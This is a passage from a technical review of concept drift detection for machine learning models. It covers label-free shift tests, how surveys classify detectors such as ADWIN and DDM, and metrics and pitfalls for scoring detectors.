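A more realistic experiment used models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, each trained on one US state's data from 2014 and applied to other states and years. The test now detected only 48% of the harmful shifts, though just 1.9% of its alarms were false. Alarms came on average about 430 examples after the shift. The version based on average error detected 1% of the harmful shifts. On such data, an alarm from a label-free test can therefore be fairly reliable, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the model still works.

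### A recent comparison on harmful and benign shifts

Nguyen and colleagues developed CALD for prior-fitted networks, a newer type of model. These networks are trained in advance on millions of artificial datasets, then take a labelled training set as part of their input and classify new examples without changing their weights. Detectron retrains copies of the model, which would take too much computation here, so CALD adjusts only the network's last layers.

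For each new batch, CALD briefly trains these layers to classify a fixed set of labelled old examples correctly while contradicting the network's original predictions on the new batch. If the new inputs resemble the old ones, these aims conflict and the loss on the old examples stays high. If the new inputs are unfamiliar, the layers can do both, so an unusually low loss on the old examples triggers the alarm. CALD sets the threshold by repeating the procedure on batches known to be unshifted.

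The researchers tested CALD with two networks, TabPFN and TabICL, on 14 shifts. They called a shift harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points and benign otherwise. The averages below, calculated from the results for each dataset, give the share of batches that triggered an alarm. Every method had a nominal false alarm rate of 5% on unshifted data.

| Signal | Seven harmful shifts | Seven benign shifts |
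|---|---|---|
| Inputs or their embeddings (maximum mean discrepancy) | 94% | 83% |
| Distribution of predicted probabilities | 88% | 53% |
| Confidence | 95% | 55% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 43% |

The model's signals raised fewer alarms on benign shifts than maximum mean discrepancy did, but none had an alarm rate close to 5%. Plain confidence did as well as the better version of CALD on harmful shifts and only 12 percentage points worse on benign ones. CALD's results may slightly overstate its performance, because the researchers chose its learning rate for each dataset using examples of the shift it had to detect. They report that a fixed rate gave similar average performance.

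The results varied greatly between datasets. On one census dataset, accuracy rose by 9.4 percentage points after the shift, yet the confidence signal and maximum mean discrepancy raised an alarm on every batch. CALD raised none. On bank marketing data, where accuracy fell by 4.4 points, CALD raised an alarm on at least 98% of batches. That shift counts as benign only because the drop is just below the cutoff, and some operators would have wanted the alarm.

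Nguyen and colleagues explain why benign alarms are hard to avoid. Let M be the region of inputs where the model is wrong. If p(y|x) stays the same, then

new error − old error = p_new(M) − p_old(M)

The model's error changes only when the share of inputs in M, the set it gets wrong, changes. A label-free monitor can't locate M, so it also reacts when inputs shift outside M. If p(y|x) changes, M changes too, and Nguyen and colleagues say CALD isn't designed for that case.

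### What a few labels add

The impossibility argument no longer applies once the operator has even a small random sample of new labels. After change A, the formerly perfect model is wrong on 10% of inputs. The chance that it is wrong on at least one of 50 randomly chosen labeled inputs is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%.

The labeled sample should be random, or at least include some random examples, because labeling only inputs near the model's boundary can miss changes elsewhere. That approach might cost less, and mistakes are usually most common near the boundary. But if the labels reversed for inputs scored between 0.8 and 0.9, a monitor that requested labels only for scores between 0.45 and 0.55 would miss the reversal. *Time to Retrain?* similarly warns that methods which select examples by a particular measure are vulnerable to changes in the data and the type of model.

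Prediction-powered inference combines a few labels with many unlabelled examples. Suppose an error estimator predicts an average error of 6% on 10,000 recent inputs. On 200 random inputs with labels, it predicts 7%, but the true error is 15%. The correction is 8 percentage points, so the combined estimate is 14%. This estimate varies less than an estimate from the 200 labels alone if the error estimator is good, and the labels still correct the estimator's bias if it is bad.

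### When the error stays the same

Even with labels, a monitor that tracks only the overall error rate can miss drift, because new mistakes can replace old ones, as the section on DDM showed. Suppose inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the model predicts class 1 for inputs above 0.5, and the true boundary moves from 0.6 to 0.4. The mistakes shift from inputs between 0.5 and 0.6 to inputs between 0.4 and 0.5, so the error rate stays at 10%.

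The correct label has changed on 20% of inputs, but the input distribution p(x) is the same. Monitors of inputs, predictions, confidence, disagreement and overall error therefore don't detect the change, and wouldn't even if they were all combined.

The change may still be harmful, because the mistakes used to be all false positives and are now all false negatives. With a fraud model, the bank would have stopped blocking legitimate payments and started missing frauds. Monitoring errors per class would detect this. The share of examples with label 1 also rises from 40% to 60%, a difference of nearly three standard errors with 100 labels per window.

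Drift can leave the best available model unchanged. Suppose there are six possible inputs in order, and the model must predict 0 below some threshold and 1 above it.

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| New label | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In both cases the best threshold lies between the fourth and fifth inputs and misclassifies one example, whose label is 1. If all six inputs are equally common, the errors per class and the class frequencies are also the same. Only comparing labels at the same inputs would reveal the drift. Retraining the same type of model would not improve accuracy, but a more flexible model could learn the new rule.

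Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023), in *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection*, prove by counting that such cases exist for every classifier type of limited complexity. Six inputs can have 2⁶ = 64 different sets of labels, but there are only seven possible thresholds and seven possible error counts, or 49 combinations, so at least two sets of labels must share the same best threshold and error. The same happens for more complex classifiers with more inputs, because the number of possible sets of labels grows faster than the number of combinations.

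Hinder and colleagues also show that, with enough data, a suitable detector can find any change in p(x) or in the joint distribution p(x, y). No detector can do the same for every change in p(y|x), even with labels, which fits the limit that Lee and colleagues proved. Hinder's group therefore suggests looking for any drift first and then testing separately whether it is real. They call the first step "unsupervised", which could mislead an operator, because the step needs labels to detect change A or the equal-error case, where it has to examine pairs (x, y).

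### Which signals respond to which changes

The following table assumes a fixed model and enough data to detect any change in the signal. "Disagreement" refers to both the disagreement between Detectron's models and STUDD's imitation error, and both depend on the models used. The last two columns require labels.

| Change | Inputs | Predictions | Confidence | Disagreement | Overall error | Labels at the same inputs |
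|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change A: boundary moves, inputs stay the same | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Change B: inputs move, model is perfect | Yes | Yes | No | Depends | No | No |
| Change B with the model's boundary at 0.55 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends | Yes | No |
| Fraud becomes more common, p(x\|y) stays the same | Yes | Yes | Usually | Depends | Yes | If classes overlap |
| First coordinate changes sign, linear model fails | Yes | No | No | Depends | Yes | No |
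| A feature that affects neither model nor label drifts | Yes | No | No | Depends | No | No |
| Equal-error case: boundary moves from 0.6 to 0.4 | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

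## How surveys classify detectors, and why they disagree

What a detector can find depends on the signal it monitors, but surveys usually classify detectors by name, and the same name can appear under opposite headings. Lalletti and Teso list ADWIN among the detectors that monitor the data, while Lu and colleagues list it among those that monitor a model's error rate. A reader who wants to know whether ADWIN needs labels could get opposite answers from the two papers.

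### Performance, model and data

In *Adaptive Information Filtering* (1998), Klinkenberg and Renz proposed an early scheme for a program that picks out news articles for a reader whose interests change. They listed three kinds of indicator that could reveal such a change: performance measures, such as the current classifier's accuracy; properties of the model, such as the complexity of its rules; and properties of the data, such as class and word frequencies. Performance measures and data properties are available for any learner, but rule complexity exists only for learners that use rules.

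FLORA belongs under two headings in this scheme because its window heuristic monitors accuracy, which is a performance measure, and coverage, which only a rule-based model has.

Klinkenberg and Renz used only performance measures in their filter, because they expected these to be the most reliable. They tested it on business news with a simulated reader whose interest switched from antitrust cases to joint ventures. With one rule learner, accuracy, recall and precision all fell sharply at the switch. The change was clearer in recall and precision, probably because most articles were irrelevant both before and after the switch. The experiments didn't test the other two kinds of indicator, so they couldn't show which kind is the most reliable.

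Methods in this scheme's "data" category can still need labels, since class frequencies can't be counted without them. Klinkenberg and Renz also describe SIFTER, a filter that groups similar documents into clusters and tracks the probability that a document in each cluster is relevant. SIFTER needs the reader's relevance judgments but doesn't use the classifier's performance. In effect, it watches a coarse version of p(y|x).

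### How the headings changed

Gama and colleagues' survey of adaptive learning groups detectors mostly by statistical method. It places CUSUM and the Page-Hinkley test under sequential analysis, DDM under control charts, and ADWIN under comparisons of two windows. A fourth group, contextual methods, includes a program that adds each example's arrival time to its features and trains a decision tree. If the tree splits on time, the concept has probably changed. The survey discusses FLORA separately, in its part on memory, as a way to choose the length of a window. Most of these categories don't specify whether the values a detector monitors come from the data or from a model.

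Lu and colleagues sort detectors into three categories: error rate, data distribution and multiple hypothesis tests. The third category is defined by how many tests a detector runs, not what it watches, so it includes both JIT, which tests the features, and Linear Four Rates, which tracks a classifier's recall and precision on each class.

Bayram and colleagues keep these three categories, though they mainly call the error-rate group "performance-based". They add a fourth, "contextual", for any detector that uses context information from the system or the data. This group includes several detectors that use graph metrics, one that uses the trend of past drifts, and EXSTREAM's method, which uses model explanations. Klinkenberg and Renz would presumably have counted explanations as a property of the model, but this scheme puts explanation-based detection in a group whose members have little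 in common.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) list the same four categories in *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* and observe that most earlier reviews had similar ones. The headings are similar, but reviewers still sort detectors under them differently. Lu and colleagues classify Linear Four Rates as a multiple-test detector, while Bayram and colleagues classify it as performance-based. Another detector measures competence, a term from case-based reasoning for how well a store of past cases covers new problems. Lu and colleagues put it under data distribution, and Bayram and colleagues call it contextual.

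Bayram and colleagues divide performance-based detectors into statistical process control, windowing and ensembles, and Khan and Sadaoui use the same three subgroups in their 2026 survey. The line between process control and windowing is hard to draw. FTDD and FPDD both compare recent predictions with older ones. The main difference is that FTDD always uses Fisher's exact test, while FPDD uses it only for small counts. Bayram and colleagues put both under windowing, but Khan and Sadaoui put FTDD under process control and FPDD under windowing.

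### Surveys that start from labels

Aguiar and Cano divide detectors into supervised, semi-supervised and unsupervised. They treat "supervised" as another name for error-rate-based and "unsupervised" as another name for data-distribution-based.

In *An overview of unsupervised drift detection methods*, Gemaque, Costa and colleagues at least implicitly reject that equation, because in their account of an earlier two-part scheme, distribution-based detectors may be supervised or unsupervised. They review 16 detectors that need few or no labels and sort them by how they handle windows. Batch detectors collect a block of examples before each test and use either all of it or a selection. Online detectors test at every example and use either a fixed or a sliding reference window.

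These headings don't separate detectors that monitor the data from those that monitor the model either. The batch group contains both NN-DVI, which compares the density of inputs in small neighbourhoods, and MD3, which tracks how many inputs fall within a classifier's margin.

Gemaque and colleagues cite an estimate that about 85% of publications on drift are about supervised methods. This may explain why surveys divide error-rate detectors so finely and often put everything else into one or two groups.

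### Where the sources put four detectors

*Continual learning for predictive maintenance* (Hurtado, Salvati and colleagues, 2023) sorts detectors into two categories, performance-based and data distribution-based. Its placements conflict directly with those of Lalletti and Teso. In the following table, a dash means the source doesn't classify the detector.

| Source | FLORA | ADWIN | DDM | EXSTREAM |
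|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klinkenberg and Renz | Performance and model properties | — | — | — |
| Gama and colleagues | Memory: variable window | Two windows | Control chart | — |
| Lu and colleagues | — | Error rate | Error rate | — |
| Bayram and colleagues | — | Performance: windowing | Performance: process control | Contextual |
| Hurtado and colleagues | Performance | Performance | Performance | — |
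| Aguiar and Cano | — | Supervised: window-based | Supervised: statistical | — |
| Lalletti and Teso | Data | Data | Model | Model |
| Khan and Sadaoui | — | Learner-based: window | Learner-based: process control | — |

Widmer and Kubat's own descriptions of FLORA count against classifying it under "data". They write of a heuristic that "constantly monitors the system's behavior". Both of FLORA2's signals, accuracy and coverage, depend on the model's rules and on labels. Lalletti and Teso may have been thinking of the window of examples that FLORA stores, but the heuristic adjusts that window rather than monitoring it.

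"Performance" fits better but leaves out coverage, which can change because of the data alone. Suppose FLORA2's only rule for positive examples is "small and red", and the rule is always right. If small red objects become rare and their number in the window falls from twelve to two, coverage falls from 6 to 1. This is below the threshold of 1.2, so FLORA2 flags possible drift even though its accuracy is still perfect. The first FLORA, which used a fixed window, fits neither description because it had no drift detector.

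The conflict over ADWIN is simpler to explain, because ADWIN can test either kind of signal. According to scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift detection.ADWIN*, the library's own learners supply it with their right and wrong predictions, and most benchmarks seem to do the same. Aguiar and Cano list ten papers that test drift detectors. The six that include ADWIN also include DDM, so they presumably gave both detectors the model's errors. Such a benchmark compares two tests on the same signal, so its results can't show whether watching the data works better than watching the model.

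Inside EXSTREAM, Lalletti and Teso themselves use ADWIN, their example of a data-based detector, to watch a model's explanations.

Nobody disputes that DDM is model-based, because its inventors defined it for a model's errors. But its test can be applied to other signals, since EXSTREAM can use DDM in place of ADWIN. The two sources that classify EXSTREAM agree that it watches explanations and differ only in the name they give its group.

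### Signal, test and labels

Most of these disagreements arise because the surveys combine three questions: what signal a detector watches, what test it applies, and whether it needs labels for new examples. "Error rate" describes a signal, "control chart" describes a test, and "supervised" describes a need for labels. If a survey uses such terms as parallel categories, some detectors will fit two of them. Linear Four Rates watches errors and also runs several tests, so Lu and colleagues and Bayram and colleagues both classify it correctly.

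The same statistical test can monitor either the data or the model's errors. Khan and Sadaoui name the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test as typical of distribution-based detectors, yet their learner-based group includes KSWIN, which they describe as applying that test to a model's errors. When each error value is 0 or 1, the test statistic, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, equals the difference between the error rates. A rise in error from 5% to 15% therefore gives a statistic of 0.10, and the test loses its usual advantage over comparing averages.

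Nor does the choice between data and model settle whether labels are necessary, as the table below shows.

| Detector | Signal | Test | Labels for new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on inputs | Each feature | Largest gap between two distributions | None |
| D3 | Inputs | How well a classifier separates old from new | None |
| SIFTER | Relevance of documents in each cluster | Change in the probability of relevance | Always |
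| HHT-AG | Features, then pairs of feature and label | Kolmogorov-Smirnov in both steps | After a suspected drift |
| MD3 | Share of inputs in the model's margin | Distance from the usual share | To confirm an alarm |
| DDM | Model's errors | Rise above the lowest error rate so far | Always |
| EXSTREAM | Distance between explanations | DDM, ADWIN or Page-Hinkley | To keep the model learning |
| ADWIN | Any sequence of numbers | Gap between averages at any split | Depends on the signal |

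HHT-AG fits poorly into any scheme that equates labels with model monitoring, because it uses labels but no classifier. As Lu and colleagues describe it, the detector first tests each feature separately. If these tests suggest drift, it requests labels for the new window and tests each feature together with the label. Lu and colleagues value it for situations where labels arrive late, because it needs fewer of them. But it requests labels only after the inputs have changed, so nothing would trigger a request in change A, where the inputs stay the same. The same multiple-test category includes its companion HHT-CU, which monitors a classifier's uncertainty and then checks the classifier's errors.

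MD3 is hard to classify for the opposite reason, since it watches a model but can raise a first alarm without labels. Gemaque and colleagues classify it as unsupervised. Bayram and colleagues classify it as performance-based, although it doesn't measure performance until it checks an alarm. Their performance-based group also includes a method that treats an ensemble's prediction as the true label, and another that compares the weights of neural networks trained on successive chunks of data. This use of "performance" is so broad that an operator who took it literally might wrongly assume that each of these detectors measures real mistakes.

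D3 shows that "learner" is ambiguous too. Khan and Sadaoui classify it as learner-based, a category they define as detectors that monitor the underlying classifier and need labelled data. But they also describe D3 as looking for a change in p(x). D3 trains a classifier only to separate old examples from new ones as part of the test, so it would work the same way without a deployed model.

These distinctions matter when a survey generalizes about a whole family of detectors. Lu and colleagues write that distribution-based detectors address drift at its root and can show where it happened, which error-rate detectors supposedly do less well. The claim about the root of drift can hold for a detector that compares pairs (x, y), but a detector that compares only inputs would miss change A. Lu and colleagues also describe an error-rate detector that can locate drift. LLDD tracks error rates at the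 nodes of a decision tree, so it can point to the region where a model has begun to fail.

### Why the two families are still useful

A full description of a detector would answer all three questions, but the simple division into data and model is useful in practice because it shows what an operator has to record and who has to provide it.

Data-based monitoring needs a stored sample of old examples and access to new ones. It can start before anyone has trained a model, and it works when a supplier keeps the model secret. If a chemical plant has five models that use the same sensors, one monitor on the sensor readings can serve all five. Model-based monitoring needs a log of each model's predictions, so the plant would need five monitors. Some model-based signals also require confidence scores, parameters or computed explanations.

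After retraining a model, the operator usually has to collect a new reference for any signal based on it, because the new model may have a different normal error rate or rely on different features. A reference sample of raw sensor readings can stay in use as long as it still represents normal operation. An alarm on those readings is a reason to check the plant or its instruments, whereas an alarm on one model's errors may come from a problem that affects only that model.

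The division's main weakness is that it leaves out labels, which are often the most expensive thing to collect. The operator therefore has to ask separately whether the detector needs labels all the time, only after a suspected drift, or never.

The division also works better for a detector as installed than for an algorithm in general. ADWIN is data-based and needs no labels when it monitors pressure readings, but it is model-based and needs labels continually when it monitors a model's errors. FLORA2, DDM and EXSTREAM are all model-based in their published forms. Lalletti and Teso's two families are therefore still valid, but both of their examples of data-based monitoring are questionable, because FLORA2 is model-based and ADWIN can be either.

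## How detectors are scored

An evaluator scores a detector by comparing its alarms with the times when drifts occurred. For real streams, those times are usually unknown. Almeida, Oliveira and colleagues point out in *Naïve Approaches to Deal With Concept Drifts* that a method that could settle whether a real stream contains drift would itself be a perfect drift detector.

Even when the drift times are known, a stream has no natural count of true negatives, the times a detector correctly raised no alarm. Suppose a detector raises two false alarms in 10,000 stable examples. If each example counts as a test, the false positive rate is 0.02%. If each block of 1,000 examples counts as a test and the alarms fall in different blocks, the rate is 20%. Cerqueira and colleagues therefore leave true negatives undefined, which rules out scores that depend on them, such as specificity.

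### Mean times and their ratio

The older measures avoid this problem by counting examples between events. Bifet, Read and colleagues (2013), in *CD-MOA*, use three of them:

- The mean time between false alarms (MTFA) is the average number of examples from one false alarm to the next when nothing changes.
- The mean time to detection (MTD) is the average detection delay, over the drifts that the detector caught.
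- The missed detection rate (MDR) is the share of drifts that the detector didn't catch.

They combine these into the mean time ratio:

MTR = (MTFA / MTD) · (1 − MDR)

If a detector raises a false alarm every 10,000 examples, detects drift after a mean delay of 200 examples and misses 20% of drifts, its score is 10,000/200 × (1 − 0.2) = 40.

Bifet, Read and their co-authors tried the ratio on simulated errors. The error rate was 20% at first and then rose by one percentage point every 100 examples. When the rise began after 10,000 examples, ADWIN caught every drift, with a mean delay of 1,063 examples. It raised a false alarm once in 5.3 million examples, so its ratio was about 5,000. An EWMA chart caught the drifts after 226 examples but raised a false alarm every 375, so its ratio was 1.7.

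The ratio can reward a detector for missing drifts. When the rise began after 1,000 examples, ADWIN caught just 13% of the drifts, yet its ratio went up to 6,150. The mean delay is calculated only from the drifts a detector catches, and for ADWIN it was 111 examples, short enough to outweigh the penalty for missing the rest.

Iovine and colleagues add that the ratio is undefined when a detector raises fewer than two false alarms, so the best detectors may get no score. Cerqueira's group objects that the mean times depend on the length of the stream and the spacing of its drifts. In a stream of 10,000 examples, false alarms can be at most 10,000 examples apart, so an average over short and long streams means little.

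### Which alarms count

All these measures need a rule for deciding which alarms are correct. Under the 2013 rule, the first alarm after a drift is correct, however late it comes, and any further alarm before the next drift is false. The two benchmarks from 2026 instead give each drift a detection window, a stretch of the stream in which an alarm counts as correct. For example, if an abrupt drift occurs at example 10,000 and the window covers the next 1,000 examples, an alarm at example 11,500 doesn't count as a correct detection of that drift.

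| Alarm at example | Bifet and colleagues | Cerqueira and colleagues | Iovine and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,500 | False | False | False |
| 10,200 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 10,600 | False | Correct | Repeated, not counted |
| 12,000 | False | False | False |
| Correct share of counted alarms | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 3 |

If the detector had raised only the alarm at 12,000, the 2013 rule would count the drift as caught with a delay of 2,000, while the other two rules would count a missed drift and a false alarm.

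Iovine's group argues that repeated alarms usually belong to the same period of poor performance, so it would be unfair to count them as false. This scoring suits an operator who ignores further alarms for a while after the first. But a system that retrains at every alarm would still have to retrain a second time.

The two benchmarks also differ on gradual drift. In the framework of Cerqueira's group, the window for a correct alarm runs from the start of the drift until a maximum delay after its end, and it can open earlier if an outside event might give advance notice. The other benchmark counts the maximum delay from the start of the drift. If a drift lasts 2,000 examples and the maximum delay is 1,000, an alarm 1,500 examples after the start is correct under the first rule and false under the second.

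Some measures need no window. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (Komorniczak, 2026) describes two based on distance. D1 is the average distance from each alarm to the nearest drift, and D2 is the average distance from each drift to the nearest alarm. For the four alarms in the table, D1 is 825 and D2 is 200. A third measure, R, compares the number of drifts with the number of alarms. D1 and D2 treat alarms before and after a drift the same, so a chance alarm just before a drift counts in the detector's favour.

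### Precision, recall and a composite score

With a window in place, Cerqueira's group can use standard measures. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Recall is the number of correct alarms divided by the sum of correct alarms and missed drifts, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Because repeated alarms for the same drift all count as correct, recall can overstate how many drifts a detector catches. If a detector raises nine alarms after one drift and none after another, its recall is 90%, although it caught only one of the two drifts. The group therefore adds episode recall, which counts each drift once and would be 50% here.

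High recall means little if precision is low. In the group's experiments, GMA, a control chart based on a moving average, had a recall of at least 0.97 for every type of drift but a precision of only 0.05 to 0.08. The detection windows covered on average about 5% of a stream with abrupt drift and 11% of one with gradual drift, so random alarms would have been about as precise as GMA's.

F1 doesn't measure delay within the window, so the framework also reports a normalized detection time, which is the average delay from the start of the drift divided by the maximum delay. It is supposed to run from 0 to 1, but it can exceed 1 for gradual drift. In the experiments, each gradual drift lasted as long as the maximum delay, so an alarm at the end of the window would have had a normalized detection time of 2.

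Iovine's group combines detection, false alarms and delay in a single score:

M₁ = TDR · (1 − FAR) · (1 − MTD / maximum delay)

TDR, the true detection rate, is the share of drifts caught. FAR, the false alarm rate, is the share of alarms that are false, leaving out repeated ones. Suppose a detector catches 8 of 10 drifts, raises 2 false alarms, and has a mean delay of 300 examples in a window of 1,000. TDR is 0.8, FAR is 2/10 = 0.2, and the delay factor is 0.7, so

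M₁ = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.448

The score lies between 0 and 1, and it is 0 if the detector finds no drifts. Unlike the mean time ratio, it is defined for a detector that never raises a false alarm. But it depends on the chosen window. With the same alarms and a window of 2,000 examples, the delay factor would be 0.85 and the score 0.544. The score also doesn't account for the length of the stream, so two false alarms lower it as much in 10,000 examples as in 10 million.

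Papers define "false alarm rate" differently, which matters when comparing their results. In the 2013 framework it is 1/MTFA, in the framework from Cerqueira's group it is the number of false alarms per fixed number of examples, and in M₁ it is the share of alarms that are false. If a detector raises two false alarms and eight correct ones in 100,000 examples, its rate is 0.02 per 1,000 examples by the second definition and 20% by the third.

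### The base learner changes the ranking

An error-rate detector's score also depends on the model that makes the errors. Iovine and colleagues ran three detectors on an artificial stream with gradual drift, using three base learners: naive Bayes, a Hoeffding tree (a decision tree that grows as examples arrive), and an adaptive version of that tree that can replace outdated branches. The table gives the mean time ratios.

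| Base learner | ADWIN | CUSUM | DDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 10.4 | 14.2 | 29.6 |
| Hoeffding tree | 8.8 | 40.4 | 1.1 |
| Adaptive Hoeffding tree | 7.2 | 22.9 | 14.4 |

DDM is the best of the three with naive Bayes and the worst with the Hoeffding tree. Part of this difference comes from how the ratio combines the measurements. With the Hoeffding tree, DDM missed 40% of the drifts instead of 70%, and its mean delay fell from about 2,690 examples to 710. But the mean time between false alarms fell from about 238,000 examples to 1,400, which outweighed both improvements in the score. An operator who could tolerate a false alarm every 1,400 examples might well prefer DDM with the Hoeffding tree, despite its score of 1.1.

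Cerqueira and colleagues report more stable results. They compared 12 detectors with five classifiers on the electricity data, after swapping some labels to create drift, and concluded that the detectors ranked in largely the same order with each classifier. But there were large exceptions. HDDM-W had the highest F1 of the 12 detectors with an adaptive random forest (0.62) but only the eighth highest with naive Bayes (0.22). Page-Hinkley scored at most 0.06 with four of the classifiers and 0.78 with the fifth.

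Iovine's group addresses the problem by giving every detector the errors of the same simple model, called Sliding Heatmap. This model divides the input space into a grid and predicts the most common label among those of the last W examples that fall in the new input's cell. If the cell is empty, it uses the adjacent cells, and if those are empty too, it guesses. After an abrupt drift, W new examples replace all the old ones, so the group also uses W as the maximum delay. They average each detector's score over nine settings of the window and grid. This makes the comparison fairer, but an operator with a different model still has to find out how a detector works with that model.

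The group chose a common model because it views drift detection as "inherently a performance-based inference problem". It also argues that only a rise in errors calls for action, so all ten detectors in its benchmark monitor errors.

This view leaves out input monitors and tests that compare labels at the same inputs. It also leaves out drifts where retraining would help even though the error rate doesn't rise.

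The view of drift also affects which alarms count as correct. Cerqueira's group counts any change in p(x, y) as drift. By that definition, an input monitor that raises an alarm in change B is right, and an error-rate detector that raises none has missed a drift. If only rising errors matter, the input monitor's alarm is false and the error-rate detector is right. A comparison of data-based and model-based monitoring can therefore depend on which definition is used. The formula for M₁ doesn't determine that choice, because it needs only the times of alarms and drifts and could score either kind of detector.

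### The accuracy of the retrained model

Many researchers score a detector without needing drift times. They replace a classifier at every alarm and treat the classifier's accuracy as a measure of the detector's quality. In *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* (2017), Albert Bifet, one of ADWIN's inventors, argues against this method. Wares, Isaacs and Elyan report in *Data stream mining* (2019) that Bifet built a fake detector that ignores the data and raises an alarm every 60 examples. With naive Bayes as the classifier, it led to higher accuracy than state-of-the-art detectors on both the electricity data and Forest Covertype, where the task is to predict the type of forest on a patch of land.

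The 2013 experiments by Bifet and colleagues had already shown the pattern on the same two datasets, again with naive Bayes.

| Detector | Electricity: alarms | Accuracy | Covertype: alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page-Hinkley | 10 | 78.0% | 117 | 80.1% |
| CUSUM | 28 | 79.2% | 286 | 81.6% |
| ADWIN | 88 | 81.0% | 1,151 | 83.2% |
| DDM | 143 | 81.2% | 4,634 | 88.0% |
| EDDM | 203 | 84.8% | 2,416 | 86.1% |
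| EWMA chart | 426 | 86.8% | 6,435 | 90.2% |

On both the electricity and Covertype datasets, a detector with more alarms always led to higher accuracy. The EWMA chart gave the highest accuracy, although it had the worst mean time ratio on the simulated errors. Repeating the last label gives 85.3% accuracy on the electricity data and about 95% on Covertype, which beats every detector in the table except the EWMA chart on the electricity data. Žliobaitė and colleagues collected 18 published results on the electricity data and found that only 6 were better than repeating the last label.

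Bifet blames runs of identical labels, which favour a model that has just restarted. An experiment by Žliobaitė's group supports this. They replaced DDM's test with random alarms and ran the detector on three versions of each dataset. On the original data, accuracy rose as alarms became more frequent. It also rose when they kept the order of the labels but shuffled the examples within each class, which should remove drift but keep the runs. When they shuffled everything, frequent alarms lowered accuracy, because each new model had less data to learn from.

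Accuracy can be misleading even without such runs. Komorniczak generated 500 artificial streams with 3 to 25 sudden drifts each and raised alarms at random. Higher accuracy was associated mainly with fewer missed drifts, but also with more false alarms and alarms further from the drifts. The design probably penalized false alarms too little. Each model learned from one block of 200 examples and then stayed fixed, so a false alarm presumably just replaced it with another model trained on 200 examples. Replacing a model that keeps learning would discard more training.

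If accuracy is what matters most to an operator, a detector should at least beat a rule that retrains without looking at the data. Almeida's group proposes random restarts as a baseline. On the electricity data, naive Bayes with a 2% chance of a restart at each example reached 83.7% accuracy, higher than with ADWIN or DDM in the table above. Differences between classifiers can also hide differences between detectors. *The Window Dilemma* reports that the type of classifier often matters more than whether it responds to drift.

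### Where known drift times come from

The simplest way to know the drift times is to generate the stream. A program can switch from one labelling rule to another at a chosen example and repeat the experiment with different random seeds. But artificial concepts are often much simpler than real ones, and a switch in the program doesn't guarantee a drift that matters. Komorniczak restarted two common generators, Sine and AGRAWAL, with a new random seed to create drift, but the classifier's accuracy hardly changed. The new seed may have left the labelling rule as it was. An evaluator who marks these switches as drifts would penalize a detector for raising no alarm.

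Another way is to add artificial drift to real data. In *Recovery Analysis for Adaptive Learning from Non-Stationary Data Streams*, Shaker and Hüllermeier mix two real datasets with the same features, such as quality ratings of red and white wines. The stream starts with red wines, and the chance that the next example is a white wine rises along an S-shaped curve. They also train the same learner on each dataset separately to see how well it could do without drift. If its accuracy is 90% on both, recovery lasts from the point where accuracy on the mixed stream falls below 85.5% (95% of 90%) until it returns to that level. Recovery time depends on the whole adaptive system, so a slow recovery could be due to the detector or the learner.

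Cerqueira's group starts from a single real dataset and shuffles it to remove any drift it already contains. They then pick a random point between 50% and 80% of the way through and change the examples after it in one of four ways:

- They drop some examples of one class.
- They give one class the label of another.
- They rearrange the features in a fixed random order.
- They drop every example in which a chosen feature is above its median.

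For gradual drift, the chance that the change applies to an example rises steadily from 0 to 1. The group repeats the procedure 50 times for each dataset and type of drift.

Shuffling a real dataset keeps the relations between features but removes seasonal patterns and runs of the same label. Clustered errors can cause false alarms on real streams, and shuffling breaks up these clusters, so false alarm rates measured afterwards are probably too low. The artificial changes may also be unlike natural ones. Workers at a plant might swap two sensor cables by mistake, but they are unlikely to rearrange all the sensors at once.

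Evaluators can leave a real stream unchanged and infer its drift times afterwards, as the EXSTREAM study did with alarms from HDDM. They can also use real data with marked drift points, such as the INSECTS streams in the benchmark by Iovine's group, though some of those drifts barely affect performance.

### Tuning on the test stream

Most detectors have settings that strongly affect their scores. Cerqueira's group complains that in many papers, researchers either don't explain how they chose these settings or tune them on the test data. A threshold that happens to suit the test stream's noise and drifts then looks better than it would on a new stream. The comparison is especially unfair if researchers tune their own detector and leave the others at their defaults, as in the ERICS experiments. Almeida's group tuned even its random baseline on the test data, choosing the best restart probability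 for each dataset after seeing the results.

The proposed remedy is leave-one-dataset-out tuning. With seven datasets, the evaluator holds one back, tries up to 30 random combinations of settings on the other six, and keeps the combination with the highest average F1. The detector then runs with those settings on the held-out dataset. The evaluator repeats this until each dataset has been the test set once. Most detectors had a higher median F1 with settings tuned on the other datasets than with their defaults.

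This resembles the position of an operator who has no record of past drifts and has to rely on experience with other streams. It is somewhat easier, because the six tuning datasets contain the same four types of artificial drift as the test set. The search also covers some detectors better than others. Thirty tries would almost certainly find the best of ADWIN's 6 possible settings, but they could cover only about 4% of SEED's 700 combinations.

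Iovine's group instead left every detector at its default settings, which also prevents tuning on the test data. They acknowledge that this probably disadvantaged some detectors. A low score in their benchmark may therefore reflect poor defaults, so it is weaker evidence against a method than a low score after tuning.

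## What direct comparisons of the two families found

Few studies have run data-based and model-based monitoring on the same drifts. Most benchmarks compare only error-rate detectors, and a few compare only input-based detectors. The comparisons that include both families used very different setups. ADWIN, for instance, was perfect on one study's version of the SEA stream and almost useless on another's.

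### The first head-to-head study

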